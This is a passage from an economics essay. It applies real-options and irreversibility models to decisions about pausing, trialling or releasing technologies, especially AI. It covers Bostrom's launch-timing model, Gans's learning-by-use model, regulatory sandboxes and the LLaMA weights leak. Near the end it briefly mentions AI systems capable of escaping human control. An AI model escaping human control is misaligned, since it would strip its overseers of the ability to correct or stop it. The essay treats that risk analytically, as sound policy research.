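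These results leave out irreversibility. Adding it strengthens the case for caution when *P* ≥ 2*A* and works against the preference effect when *P* is smaller. In a simulation with *γ* = 0.5, Gollier and colleagues compared no information with a signal that would move the probability of the worse outcome from 50 percent to either 30 or 70 percent. With irreversibility, the prospect of this signal lowered the best first-period consumption from 10 units to less than 2. With *γ* = 2, improving the signal slightly lowered consumption at some levels of accuracy and raised it at others.

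For learning to favour caution under every kind of risk, *v* must meet a stricter requirement. It must belong to a particular family of functions, which includes constant relative risk aversion with *γ* below 1. Gollier and colleagues show that for any *v* outside the wider family, learning favours caution for some risks and more consumption for others.

### How often does the effect fail?

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defended the effect against these results by arguing that the conditions in the literature are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails one of them may still show the effect. This argument applies in ambiguous cases but not when the slope is convex, as in the first chemical example, because Epstein's theorem then guarantees that learning won't reduce the first release.

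Narain and colleagues questioned which choice counts as flexible. In one of Epstein's models, a firm orders machinery before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning lowers the order if workers can easily replace machines and raises it if they can't, so Epstein found no general effect. Narain and colleagues measured flexibility by the range of output the firm could still produce. By that measure, a small stock of machinery is more flexible in the first case and a large one in the second, so the prospect of learning moves the firm towards flexibility in both.

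Narain and colleagues accept that the prospect of learning does not always favour restraint in Epstein's model of saving. In that model, a person learns something about future investment returns before making a second saving decision. If their relative risk aversion is above 1, the prospect of learning leads them to save less now, although saving would keep more options open. In standard expected-utility models, high risk aversion also means a strong wish to keep consumption even over time. Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations and found that learning reduced saving only when people were unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another, whatever their risk aversion.

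They considered this a special case and argued that the effect survives when a decision-maker simply adds up benefits over time. The chemical example is a counterexample. In that example, the government adds up its gains across periods, but learning still favours a larger first release because the harm builds up.

A later, more general result also supports caution. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) replaced Epstein's condition on *J* with a necessary and sufficient condition on the payoffs and constraints. They found that the effect of future information is generically ambiguous, and they identified all the types of model that give a definite answer. These include the classical models, which helps explain why the irreversibility effect once looked more general than it is.

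### Release-or-hold decisions and gradual rollouts

If the choice between releasing a technology and holding it back is truly all-or-nothing, it meets nearly all the conditions, even if the government is risk-averse and the harm builds up over time. Two requirements remain: information must arrive even if nobody uses the technology, and that information must be useless once the technology is released. An organism that spreads by itself comes close to meeting the second. Releasing it at one site may amount to releasing it everywhere, so even a small trial may be an all-or-nothing choice.

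For a gradual rollout, the irreversibility effect is reliable if early use matters later only because the government can't reduce it. Irrevocable licences are an example, if the harm in each period depends only on how many people are using the technology then. The condition fails if the harm depends on everything released so far, as with a persistent chemical. The effect is also unreliable if the government can pay to withdraw the technology. Mäler shows that when reversal has a fixed cost per unit, learning has no general effect on how much to develop at first.

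When the effect fails, the best policy may still be far from full release. In the first chemical example, learning raises the best initial release from 50 to 60, where full release is 100. A government that allowed nothing in period one could expect a payoff of 37.5, compared with 60 under the best limit. A complete ban or pause would therefore give up much of the technology's potential benefit, and the government would do better to set a cap and revise it when the news arrives.

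## The costs of waiting that cannot be recovered

Restraint also causes permanent losses. A government that restricts a technology and later finds it safe can lift the restriction, but companies won't get back what they spent on complying, and people who died in the meantime will never benefit from the technology. In the worked example, the only loss from waiting was the first-period gain of 10. Real losses may be far larger, and they can grow with every year of delay.

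### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Kolstad's two opposing motives, to avoid lasting pollution and to avoid wasting money on pollution controls, also affect when a government should regulate. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, working paper 1998, journal article 2000) calculates the best time to regulate when both motives are present. "Waiting" in that model means delaying regulation, the opposite of delaying a technology's release.

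A pollutant builds up and decays at a rate of *δ* a year. Each ton in the environment does *θ* dollars of damage a year, and *θ* moves up and down at random with volatility *σ*. The government has one chance to cut emissions to zero. This costs *k* dollars for each ton of yearly emissions, and nobody can recover the money. If *r* is the interest rate and *θ* has no trend, the government should act once *θ* reaches

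*θ*\* = [*γ*/(*γ* − 1)] × *k* × *r* × (*r* + *δ*), where *γ* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/*σ*²)

The terms after the square bracket give the threshold from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The fraction in the bracket is always above 1 and increases with uncertainty.

In Pindyck's numerical example, ending emissions of 300,000 tons a year costs $2 billion. The interest rate is 4 percent, the pollutant decays at 2 percent a year, and the damage per ton has a volatility of 20 percent. Ordinary analysis, which ignores the value of waiting, would favour acting once the damage reaches $16 a ton. Including that value doubles the threshold, so the government should wait until the damage reaches $32. At the current $20, acting at once has a net value of $0.5 billion, while the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion. If the pollutant never decayed, the two thresholds would drop to about $11 and $21. Permanent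 damage therefore favours earlier action, but at $20 the government should still wait.

Greater uncertainty always means more delay in this model. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to a whole future of costs, whereas a short delay adds only a little more pollution. The reverse may be true of a dangerous technology. During a month without a restriction, someone could release an organism that nobody can recall, while the restriction itself might begin with cheap measures. In a climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting to cut emissions can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points are close. Deciding whether to wait therefore requires estimating the sizes of both irreversibilities.

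### The case against regulating early

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses real options analysis to argue against passing AI bills early. Regulators have what Rinehart calls a "regulatory real option", meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. A new rule uses up some of that flexibility, and a rushed one may address the wrong problem. Rinehart also argues that AI is far from unregulated, since the US federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents, and powers over consumer protection and product recalls. Rinehart considers detecting existential risks more important than preventing them.

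This argument depends on whether a later law would still work. If the government in the worked example could withdraw the technology completely after bad news, releasing it now and regulating only if necessary would be worth 10 + (0.7 × 100) = 80, more than the 70 from holding it back. If a later law would achieve nothing, releasing now is worth only 35. The two policies are equally good when a later law has about a 78 percent chance of working.

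Sunk costs make Rinehart's case stronger. Suppose setting up a restriction has an unrecoverable cost of 10. An early restriction always incurs that cost, but a late one incurs it only after bad news, so the break-even chance that a late restriction will work falls to about 62 percent. For software that screens job applicants, a regulator could reasonably expect to exceed that, because it can order companies to stop using the product. For an AI model that anyone can download and copy, the chance is probably much lower. Detection is also of little use there unless someone can still act on the findings.

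Laws are usually easier to undo than releases of this kind. Repealing a law takes a majority in a legislature, whereas recalling a published model would take the cooperation of everyone who has a copy. Repeal can't recover the money that firms have already spent, but it ends future costs. Pindyck treats every cost of a policy as sunk from the day of adoption, and concedes that this "may be extreme". He also calls it extreme to assume that governments could never revise a regulation, although he expects revisions to be rare because political consensus is hard to reach. He cites a 1994 study by Kolstad in which temporary cuts in emissions did better than permanent ones. Political obstacles to repeal can still be formidable, and Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban.

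### Lives lost during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, as Bostrom supposes, delaying it would lead to deaths that no later decision could reverse. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but could also die while waiting.

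Bostrom's timing model allows a launch on any date, as did an earlier model by Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which weighed the background risks of waiting against the risk of a botched launch. Bostrom keeps the 40 and 1,400 years of his simplest model and assumes that:

- Without superintelligence, people have a constant yearly death rate *m*₀ of 1/40.
- After a successful launch, the rate drops to *m*₁, or 1/1,400.
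- A launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀. Safety research lowers this risk by a fraction *g* each year, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

If the launch takes place after *t* years, the average person alive today can expect to live for

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

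*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less and safety is improving, it is best to launch at once. In other words, it is best to launch as soon as the risk is no higher than (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The table applies these formulas to an initial risk of 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Best wait | Expected years of life |
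|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 700 |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 774 |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 910 |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years | 1,059 |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 1,231 |

About 2.5 percent of people die in a year of waiting, but with a 50 percent risk of a failed launch, half of them would have died anyway. The year therefore lowers the average person's chance of a very long life by roughly 1.2 percentage points. If safety research reduces the risk by 1 percent a year, the first year lowers it only to 49.5 percent, which isn't enough to make up for those deaths. If research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year, the first year lowers it by 2.5 percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile.

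Faster progress on safety has two opposite effects on the length of the wait. It lengthens the wait by making a safer launch worth holding out for, and shortens it by letting researchers reach any given level of safety sooner. The first effect is stronger when progress is slow, and the second when it is fast. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year.

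If safety research achieves nothing, waiting can't improve the odds, and the only choice is between launching at once and never launching. Never launching is better only if the risk exceeds the simplest model's break-even point of 97 percent. Discounting lowers that point, so never launching is the better choice much more often. It also makes some waits much longer. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, Bostrom's tables give a best wait of 142 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 0.1 percent a year. At the model's death rate, only about 3 percent of the people now alive would be left by then, so for today's population the result is almost the same as a permanent ban.

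In most other cases, the model's results support a temporary restriction. Suppose again that the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 percent and falls by 20 percent a year. A two-year pause would raise life expectancy from 700 years under an immediate launch to about 908, more than half of the gain from the ideal wait of 7.3 years. A 30-year ban would leave people now alive with about 682 years, slightly fewer than an immediate launch would. The first years of delay reduce the risk most, while people keep dying at the same rate throughout.

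### How robust are the results?

The best length of wait depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, which depends partly on what people do with the time. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause lowers the total hazard only if the growth in safety knowledge during that month outweighs the hazard the pause itself adds. That growth depends on the share of research effort that goes into safety.

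In a more elaborate model, Bostrom also drops the assumption of constant progress. He expects safety research to advance fastest after developers have a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. The best pause in that model often comes at this stage and lasts months or a few years. In many scenarios, developers should reach that stage sooner than they otherwise would. An early pause might also make the public less willing to accept another when it would do more good. And if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, ending it could cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability. Restricting those too would reduce that danger, but it would cost more and be harder to enforce.

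Delay harms some people more than others. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, Bostrom's formula, applied to individuals, gives a best wait of about 15 years for someone who can expect to live another 60. Someone with 10 years left would do best with an immediate launch. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, many of whom are old or ill, would generally favour an earlier launch.

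The best length of wait depends on the assumed gain in lifespan, and Bostrom acknowledged in an online discussion of the paper that the figure of 1,400 years was somewhat arbitrary. If the risk falls by 5 percent a year, raising the figure to a million years shortens the best wait only from 8.8 to 8.2 years. Lowering it has a much larger effect. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the best wait would be about 74 years with the risk falling by 1 percent a year, 30 years at 5 percent and 12 years at 20 percent. The case for a short delay therefore depends on the expectation that superintelligence would nearly eliminate death from ageing, and would do so for nearly everyone.

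Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, in which case fewer people would die during a given wait. Bostrom gives the example of a world confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because that would add less risk of death than a ten-year wait does today. Some readers objected that the paper treats this as a side scenario and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch.

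A more basic criticism is that the model leaves out future generations. Bostrom replied that he does not think focusing on people now alive is the correct view all things considered, though it might form part of a more complex one. One reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make the future safer for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would drop from about 19 percent to 6 percent, and people alive today could still expect about 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120.

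Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model also leaves out much of what living people want. They may want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that some such wishes favor a shorter wait, since people also want their parents to live. He accepted that the wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis, which the paper does not include.

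The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!*. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom holds that a study of the trade-offs can inform whoever makes the decision, just as a surgeon's figures can inform a patient. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but a patient may refuse an operation that would raise their life expectancy, and the formula does not account for such a refusal.

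### Would this reasoning have delayed the Industrial Revolution?

Some people object that arguments from option value would justify too much delay. Industrialisation was vast and practically irreversible, and nobody could foresee its effects. If irreversibility and uncertainty were enough to justify waiting, they would have justified postponing industrialisation and many social and moral changes that people now welcome.

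A defender of caution can answer that a good outcome doesn't prove the gamble was wise, and that delay might have been the right choice given what people knew in 1780. But waiting has quasi-option value only if people learn something they can use, and it's hard to see how they could have learned much about the effects of factories and coal on wages, cities or the climate by postponing them. Most of that knowledge came from living in industrial societies. In the worked example, a government that learns nothing by waiting should release the technology at once. The objection therefore defeats a general rule of delaying large changes, but not the calculation itself.

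The history gives a reason to worry about underestimating the cost of delay. In the worked example, underestimating what people lose in the first period could reverse the decision, because releasing now becomes the better choice once that loss exceeds 45. Underestimating the eventual benefits would not have changed the decision. If the good outcome brought a gain of 1,000 instead of 100, waiting with learning would be worth 700 and releasing now 665, so waiting would still be better. A planner in 1780 might easily have underestimated the first-period loss. Postponing industrialisation by thirty years could have delayed later improvements in income and medicine by about as long, and nobody could have compensated the people who died before those improvements arrived.

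Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised the opposite historical objection to Bostrom's approach. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. The formula does imply that, with the same life expectancies and no prospect of reducing the risk, they should have accepted a 95 percent chance of extinction, and with it the same chance that nobody alive today would have been born.

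## Learning by waiting and learning by use

Postponing industrialisation would have taught people little about industrial societies, and other restrictions can likewise teach little about the technologies they restrict. In the worked example, the government knows by period two whether the technology is dangerous, even if nobody has used it. In their 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann conceded that information rarely arrives just because time passes. Someone usually has to pay for research, and sometimes nobody can get the information without using the technology.

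### Four sources of information

| Source | Example | Available under a ban on use? | Available if the ban also covers research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A slow side effect appears in people exposed before the ban | Yes | Yes |
| Research | Experts probe an unreleased AI model for dangerous abilities | Yes | No |
| Small trials | A city allows a few driverless cars on its streets | Only with an exemption | No |
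| Full use | Schools find out how chatbots affect learning | No | No |

People can learn about a technology by waiting, through time and research, or by using it, in trials or in full use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. They note that learning by use risks irreversibly scaling up something dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

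Waiting reveals little about a technology that nobody has used. It helps most when some people have already been exposed, because some side effects appear only after years. Faster adoption also speeds up learning less when harms are slow to appear. If a chemical takes ten years to cause cancer, exposing a million people this year instead of a thousand won't reveal the cancer this year.

Fisher and Hanemann expected research to answer most questions about environmental costs, as in their example of the wild species. Research alone may not answer questions about the benefits of development. For example, a company probably has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast to be worth extracting.

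AI's harms, too, may become clear only through use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that regulators already screen drugs and building designs before use, which works if a product behaves the same in the laboratory as outside it. That is less likely when the harm depends on how people respond. Generative AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, or help them through personalised teaching. A short trial can't show which effect will be larger once schools have adapted. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of this research, also lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before deployment.

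### When only development provides the information

Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, considered a planner who can learn the truth about a piece of land only by developing some of it, however little. In this case, the value of later information favours some development now, even if it is irreversible. Miller and Lad made the same point independently that year, in *Flexibility, Learning, and Irreversibility in Environmental Decisions*.

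The worked example shows why. Suppose the government can release the technology on any scale, with gains and losses in proportion, and can later expand its use but not reduce it. Only use provides information. Holding back is then worth 25 and full release 35, as before. If 1 percent of full use is enough to reveal the truth, a trial of that size is worth 0.1 in the first period. In the second, the government either expands to full use and gains 100, or is left with 1 percent of the loss of 150. The total is

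0.1 + (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 1.5) = 69.65

This is almost as good as the 70 from learning without any use. If the government needed half of full use to learn the truth, the trial would still be worth 52.5.

Fisher and Hanemann accepted this result but argued that its importance depends on whether the information requires development in each case, and how much development it takes. They thought learning without development was often the more relevant case.

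A small trial is useful because it leaves most of the decision open. If the technology is all-or-nothing and irreversible, the government learns by use only after it can no longer act on what it learns. Quasi-option value is then zero, and the government has to decide on its present estimate. In the worked example, where the chance of a good outcome is 70 percent, it should release the technology at once. If the chance were 50 percent, it should never release the technology unless research could provide the missing information.

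### How much use is worth the risk?

Gans replaces the fixed amount of use needed for learning with a chance of detection that rises with adoption. A planner chooses a level of adoption between 0 and 1 in each of two periods, *x*₁ and then *x*₂. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* per period, and also causes damage *d* if the technology is harmful. Because *d* is larger than *b*, the planner would not use a technology known to be harmful. The prior probability of harm is *µ*, and the planner discounts second-period payoffs by a factor *δ*.

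If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out after period one with probability *x*₁. There are no false alarms. If no harm appears, the probability of harm falls to

*µ*(1 − *x*₁)/(1 − *µx*₁)

For example, if the prior is 30 percent and adoption is at half its maximum, a period without visible harm lowers the probability to about 18 percent. With no adoption, it stays at 30 percent.

Let *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and *δ* = 0.9. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt the technology fully if *µ* were below 1/3 and not at all otherwise.

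**Reversible adoption.** If the planner can withdraw the technology after period one, full adoption is worth

(*b* − *µd*) + *δ*(1 − *µ*)*b*

The first term is the expected payoff while the planner is learning. The second counts later benefits only if the technology is safe, because the planner would withdraw a harmful one. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile up to

*µ* = (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*) = 1.9/3.9 ≈ 0.49

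At a 40 percent probability of harm, for instance, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in period one and gain 0.54 in period two, so the prospect of learning justifies a risk that would otherwise not be worth taking.

**Irreversible adoption.** If the planner can't reduce adoption later, a larger first step makes detection more likely but leaves less of the decision open. As long as the planner would expand to full adoption after seeing no harm, the total expected payoff is

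(*x*₁ + *δ*)(*b* − *µd*) + *δµ*(*d* − *b*)*x*₁(1 − *x*₁)

The last term is the value of the information. It multiplies the chance of detecting harm, *x*₁, by the share of adoption that the planner can still prevent, 1 − *x*₁. It is zero at both extremes and highest at one half. The best first-period adoption, where it lies between 0 and 1, is

*x*₁* = ½ + (*b* − *µd*)/[2*δµ*(*d* − *b*)]

Full adoption is best only if *µ* is at most about 0.21. At *µ* = 0.3, the best level is about 0.59, which is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full adoption and 0.09 for holding back in period one. Some adoption remains better than none until *µ* reaches about 0.375, where the best level falls from about 0.41 to zero. This threshold is higher than the one-in-three limit for a planner who expects to learn nothing.

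These figures follow from the payoffs that Gans states, but some formulas printed in the January 2024 draft are inconsistent with those payoffs. One would make reversible adoption worthwhile up to a 90 percent probability of harm, where its expected value would be about −1.6. Another would raise the best level of irreversible adoption at *µ* = 0.3 from 0.59 to 0.77. A third would extend partial adoption up to *µ* = 0.42. The errors do not overturn the main conclusion that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. This conclusion also appears in the abstract of the published version, Gans (2025).

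### Learning in the laboratory

Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which the chance of detecting harm is fixed at *λ* regardless of how much people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, similarly assume that information arrives with time. The table shows the best level of first-period adoption under both assumptions, with an 80 percent chance of detection in the laboratory.

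| Probability of harm | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 78% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With lab learning, early adoption provides no extra information. If adoption is reversible, the planner should follow the ordinary rule and adopt whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage. If adoption is irreversible, the planner should allow none at probabilities of harm where a planner who learns only by use would allow substantial adoption. The argument for a pause therefore depends heavily on how good the laboratory is.

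At *µ* = 0.3, holding back while the laboratory works is worth 0.09 + 0.54*λ*. This exceeds the 0.19 from full irreversible adoption if the laboratory's chance of detecting harm is above about 19 percent, and the 0.28 from learning through partial use if that chance is above about 35 percent. A government may be able to learn in both ways. If research and use would each detect harm independently, the same payoffs imply that a complete pause is best once research alone has about a 59 percent chance of detecting it. Below that, combining research with some use is best.

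### How large should a trial be?

A well-designed trial can provide much of the information from full use while exposing far fewer people. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model such trials as beta tests, in which a developer gives a product to a limited group of users before general release. If *m* people take part, the chance of obtaining useful information is

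(*m*/*κ*)^*α*

where *κ* is the number of participants needed to be certain of getting it and *α* is between 0 and 1. The smaller *α* is, the more a small trial can teach. If *α* is one half, for example, a quarter of the necessary participants give a 50 percent chance of success.

The best size also depends on a ratio, Λ. Its numerator is the expected later gain per person in the population from having the information, and its denominator is the expected loss per participant during the trial, with both adjusted for discounting. When immediate full release looks harmful on average, a regulator should include

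*m* = *κ*(*α*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

people, up to a maximum of *κ*, where *N* is the population. Suppose *N* is one million, *κ* is 100,000, *α* is one half and Λ is 0.1. The best trial has 25,000 participants, or 2.5 percent of the population, and a 50 percent chance of producing the information. If the later gain were twice as large, it would be worth testing the full 100,000.

In this model, some testing is always worthwhile for a technology that looks too risky to release. This result assumes that trials have no fixed costs, which would make some of them not worth running, and that the product can be withdrawn afterwards.

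Developers bear only part of the harm from their products and may underestimate it, so they would tend to run trials that are too large, or release products without a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator decide whether a product needs a trial and, once the results are in, whether to permit wider release. They point to regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products on limited numbers of users under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted them. The paper also cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a limited rollout meant to reveal risks before wider deployment.

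In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) likewise prefers trials to a general pause. He accepts that AI's unintended consequences may be hard to reverse, but recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

### Keeping research open

A ban on using a technology still allows research, unless the ban covers that too. In Gans's model with *µ* = 0.3 and an 80 percent chance of detection in the laboratory, waiting is worth about 0.52. If the ban stopped laboratory research too, it would remove the main reason for waiting, which would then be worth only 0.09, less than the 0.19 from full irreversible adoption. Economic Policy likewise concludes that, unless policymakers are already very worried about AI, a pause is worthwhile only if they can use it to investigate the harms.

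The same is true when research makes a technology safer, not only when it reveals how safe the technology already is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a period of rapid AI progress, using judgements from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In its model, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent without a pause. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it to 40 percent if safety research keeps its usual share of computing power. By the paper's formula, moving the computing power for capability research to safety research would lower it to about 15 percent. If nothing were learned, the pause would raise the probability to about 76 percent, because people would spend another year exposed to the existing AI model.

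In that model, a pause is most valuable at the start and eventually does more harm than good, because more capable AI systems are more dangerous to have around and less of the risk lies ahead. This can change if stronger systems also make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, but developers would have to build those systems first.

The main difficulty with exempting research from a ban is that some experiments require people to create what the ban is meant to prevent. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban to include research into improved AI algorithms. Such a ban would give up useful knowledge, but if an algorithm could help someone build superintelligence and spread as easily as a published paper, discovering it might itself be an irreversible release. The case for an exemption is stronger for research that tests or improves safety without creating or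 spreading the dangerous capability. When safety research can't be separated from that capability, the government has to weigh the information it would gain against the risk of the experiment, as it would for a trial.

Research bans can also block valuable improvements to a technology. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, considers two competing designs for a technology, each of which might be harmful. More research could improve the leading design so much that it would be worth using even if the harm turned out to be real. Gans generally prefers making developers liable for the harm they cause to banning the research. Liability would not be a practical substitute for a ban if the harm were so large that nobody would be left to sue or pay.

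### The 2023 letter in hindsight

In its 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, not on AI research in general. It wanted researchers to concentrate on making existing systems safer, more reliable and easier to interpret, and called for robust public funding of technical safety research. During the pause, researchers could therefore have developed safety tests, auditors could have practised on GPT-4, and others could have studied its effects on work and education.

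It would have produced much less information about more powerful models, because it would have prevented even small trials of them. How much that matters depends on how far lessons from one model apply to the next. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, the two designs have independent risks, so using one at full scale reveals nothing about the other. Successive AI models have more in common than those designs do, but a stronger model may have dangerous abilities that GPT-4 lacked, and experience with GPT-4 would not have revealed them directly.

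Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that the call for a pause now "seems premature" because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers. They still support limits on how quickly firms can scale up a technology, but suggest that it may be too early for any such policy.

Going ahead without significant harm is weak evidence about whether the risk was worth taking. Suppose that in 2023 a government thought the risk of catastrophe from going ahead was either 1 percent or 20 percent, with equal probability, for an average of 10.5 percent. After going ahead safely, it should lower that average only to about 9.5 percent, because a safe outcome was likely either way. If a 10.5 percent risk was too high to accept in 2023, going ahead was the wrong decision even though no catastrophe followed.

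The argument from learning is stronger, because it doesn't depend on luck. People could reasonably have predicted in 2023 that training and using better models would teach them things that a pause could not. Guerreiro and colleagues quote a similar argument from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". But a six-month pause would only have postponed those lessons. That delay and the loss of six months of benefits have to be weighed against whatever the pause would have contributed to safety, a comparison Koh and Sanguanmoo do not attempt.

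A safe record so far is also weak evidence about more capable systems. In Gans's model, a period without visible harm is reassuring only to the extent that adoption would have exposed the harm. Years of widespread use can give good evidence about fraud or misinformation from existing models. But if the main danger comes from systems capable enough to escape human control, using weaker ones may have had almost no chance of revealing it, and the estimated probability of that harm should change little.

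## Technologies that can be partly withdrawn after release

Gans's two cases, in which adoption is either fully reversible or impossible to reduce, are extremes. A government can usually withdraw part of what it has released, at some cost and after some delay. The worked example treats a harmful release as final. If partial withdrawal is possible, release may be the better choice even when waiting would reveal whether the technology is harmful.

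### What may outlast a withdrawal

The most obvious obstacle to withdrawing a technology is that people may keep copies. In February 2023 Meta began giving researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to remove them but had no way to delete copies on private computers. The leak came to matter less as better models replaced LLaMA, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would stay dangerous however old it was. A gene drive, a genetic change engineered to pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring, would make its own copies. A second drive might overwrite the first, but it wouldn't restore the original wild population.

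Users may also come to depend on a technology. Refrigerators and aerosol sprays once relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol and its later amendments, rich countries ended most CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Manufacturers had found substitutes, and the parties allowed exemptions for uses that still lacked them, such as asthma inhalers. Dependence can make withdrawal hard even when the technology is easy to switch off. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because users protested. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after learning that they harm students.

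The CFC phase-out ended dependence on the chemicals but couldn't immediately undo their damage to the ozone layer. Some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, and scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until the 2060s.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people can lose even the ability to build an atomic bomb, although knowledge seems the hardest thing to take back. Designers rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. If designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what the designers knew.

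The history of the atomic bomb gives this argument some support. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries, because physicists thought designing the weapon would be easy once they had the fissile material. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had provided a detailed description. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but its copy took five years and had a different design.

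These delays are imperfect evidence, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie also gives three reasons not to overstate the difficulty of reinvention. People would know that a bomb was possible, they could learn relevant skills in the nuclear power industry, and they might settle for a cruder weapon than any government has built. He compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, in that it would slow rearmament and give inspectors more time to detect it.

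The United States had to wait more than a year to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads, partly because it had trouble restarting production of a single component, a classified material called Fogbank. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes government auditors who found that the responsible agency had kept few records and had lost nearly all its experts. The agency replied, in a response reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that it had never forgotten the recipe, but had dismantled the factory and then lost many experienced staff to retirement. On either account, ending production had made it slow to resume.

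A lack of skills is much less of an obstacle to using a published AI model. Someone with a bomb design still has to learn how to make the bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights already has the finished product. Letting skills fade could therefore work for models that have not been trained yet, but not for those already in circulation.

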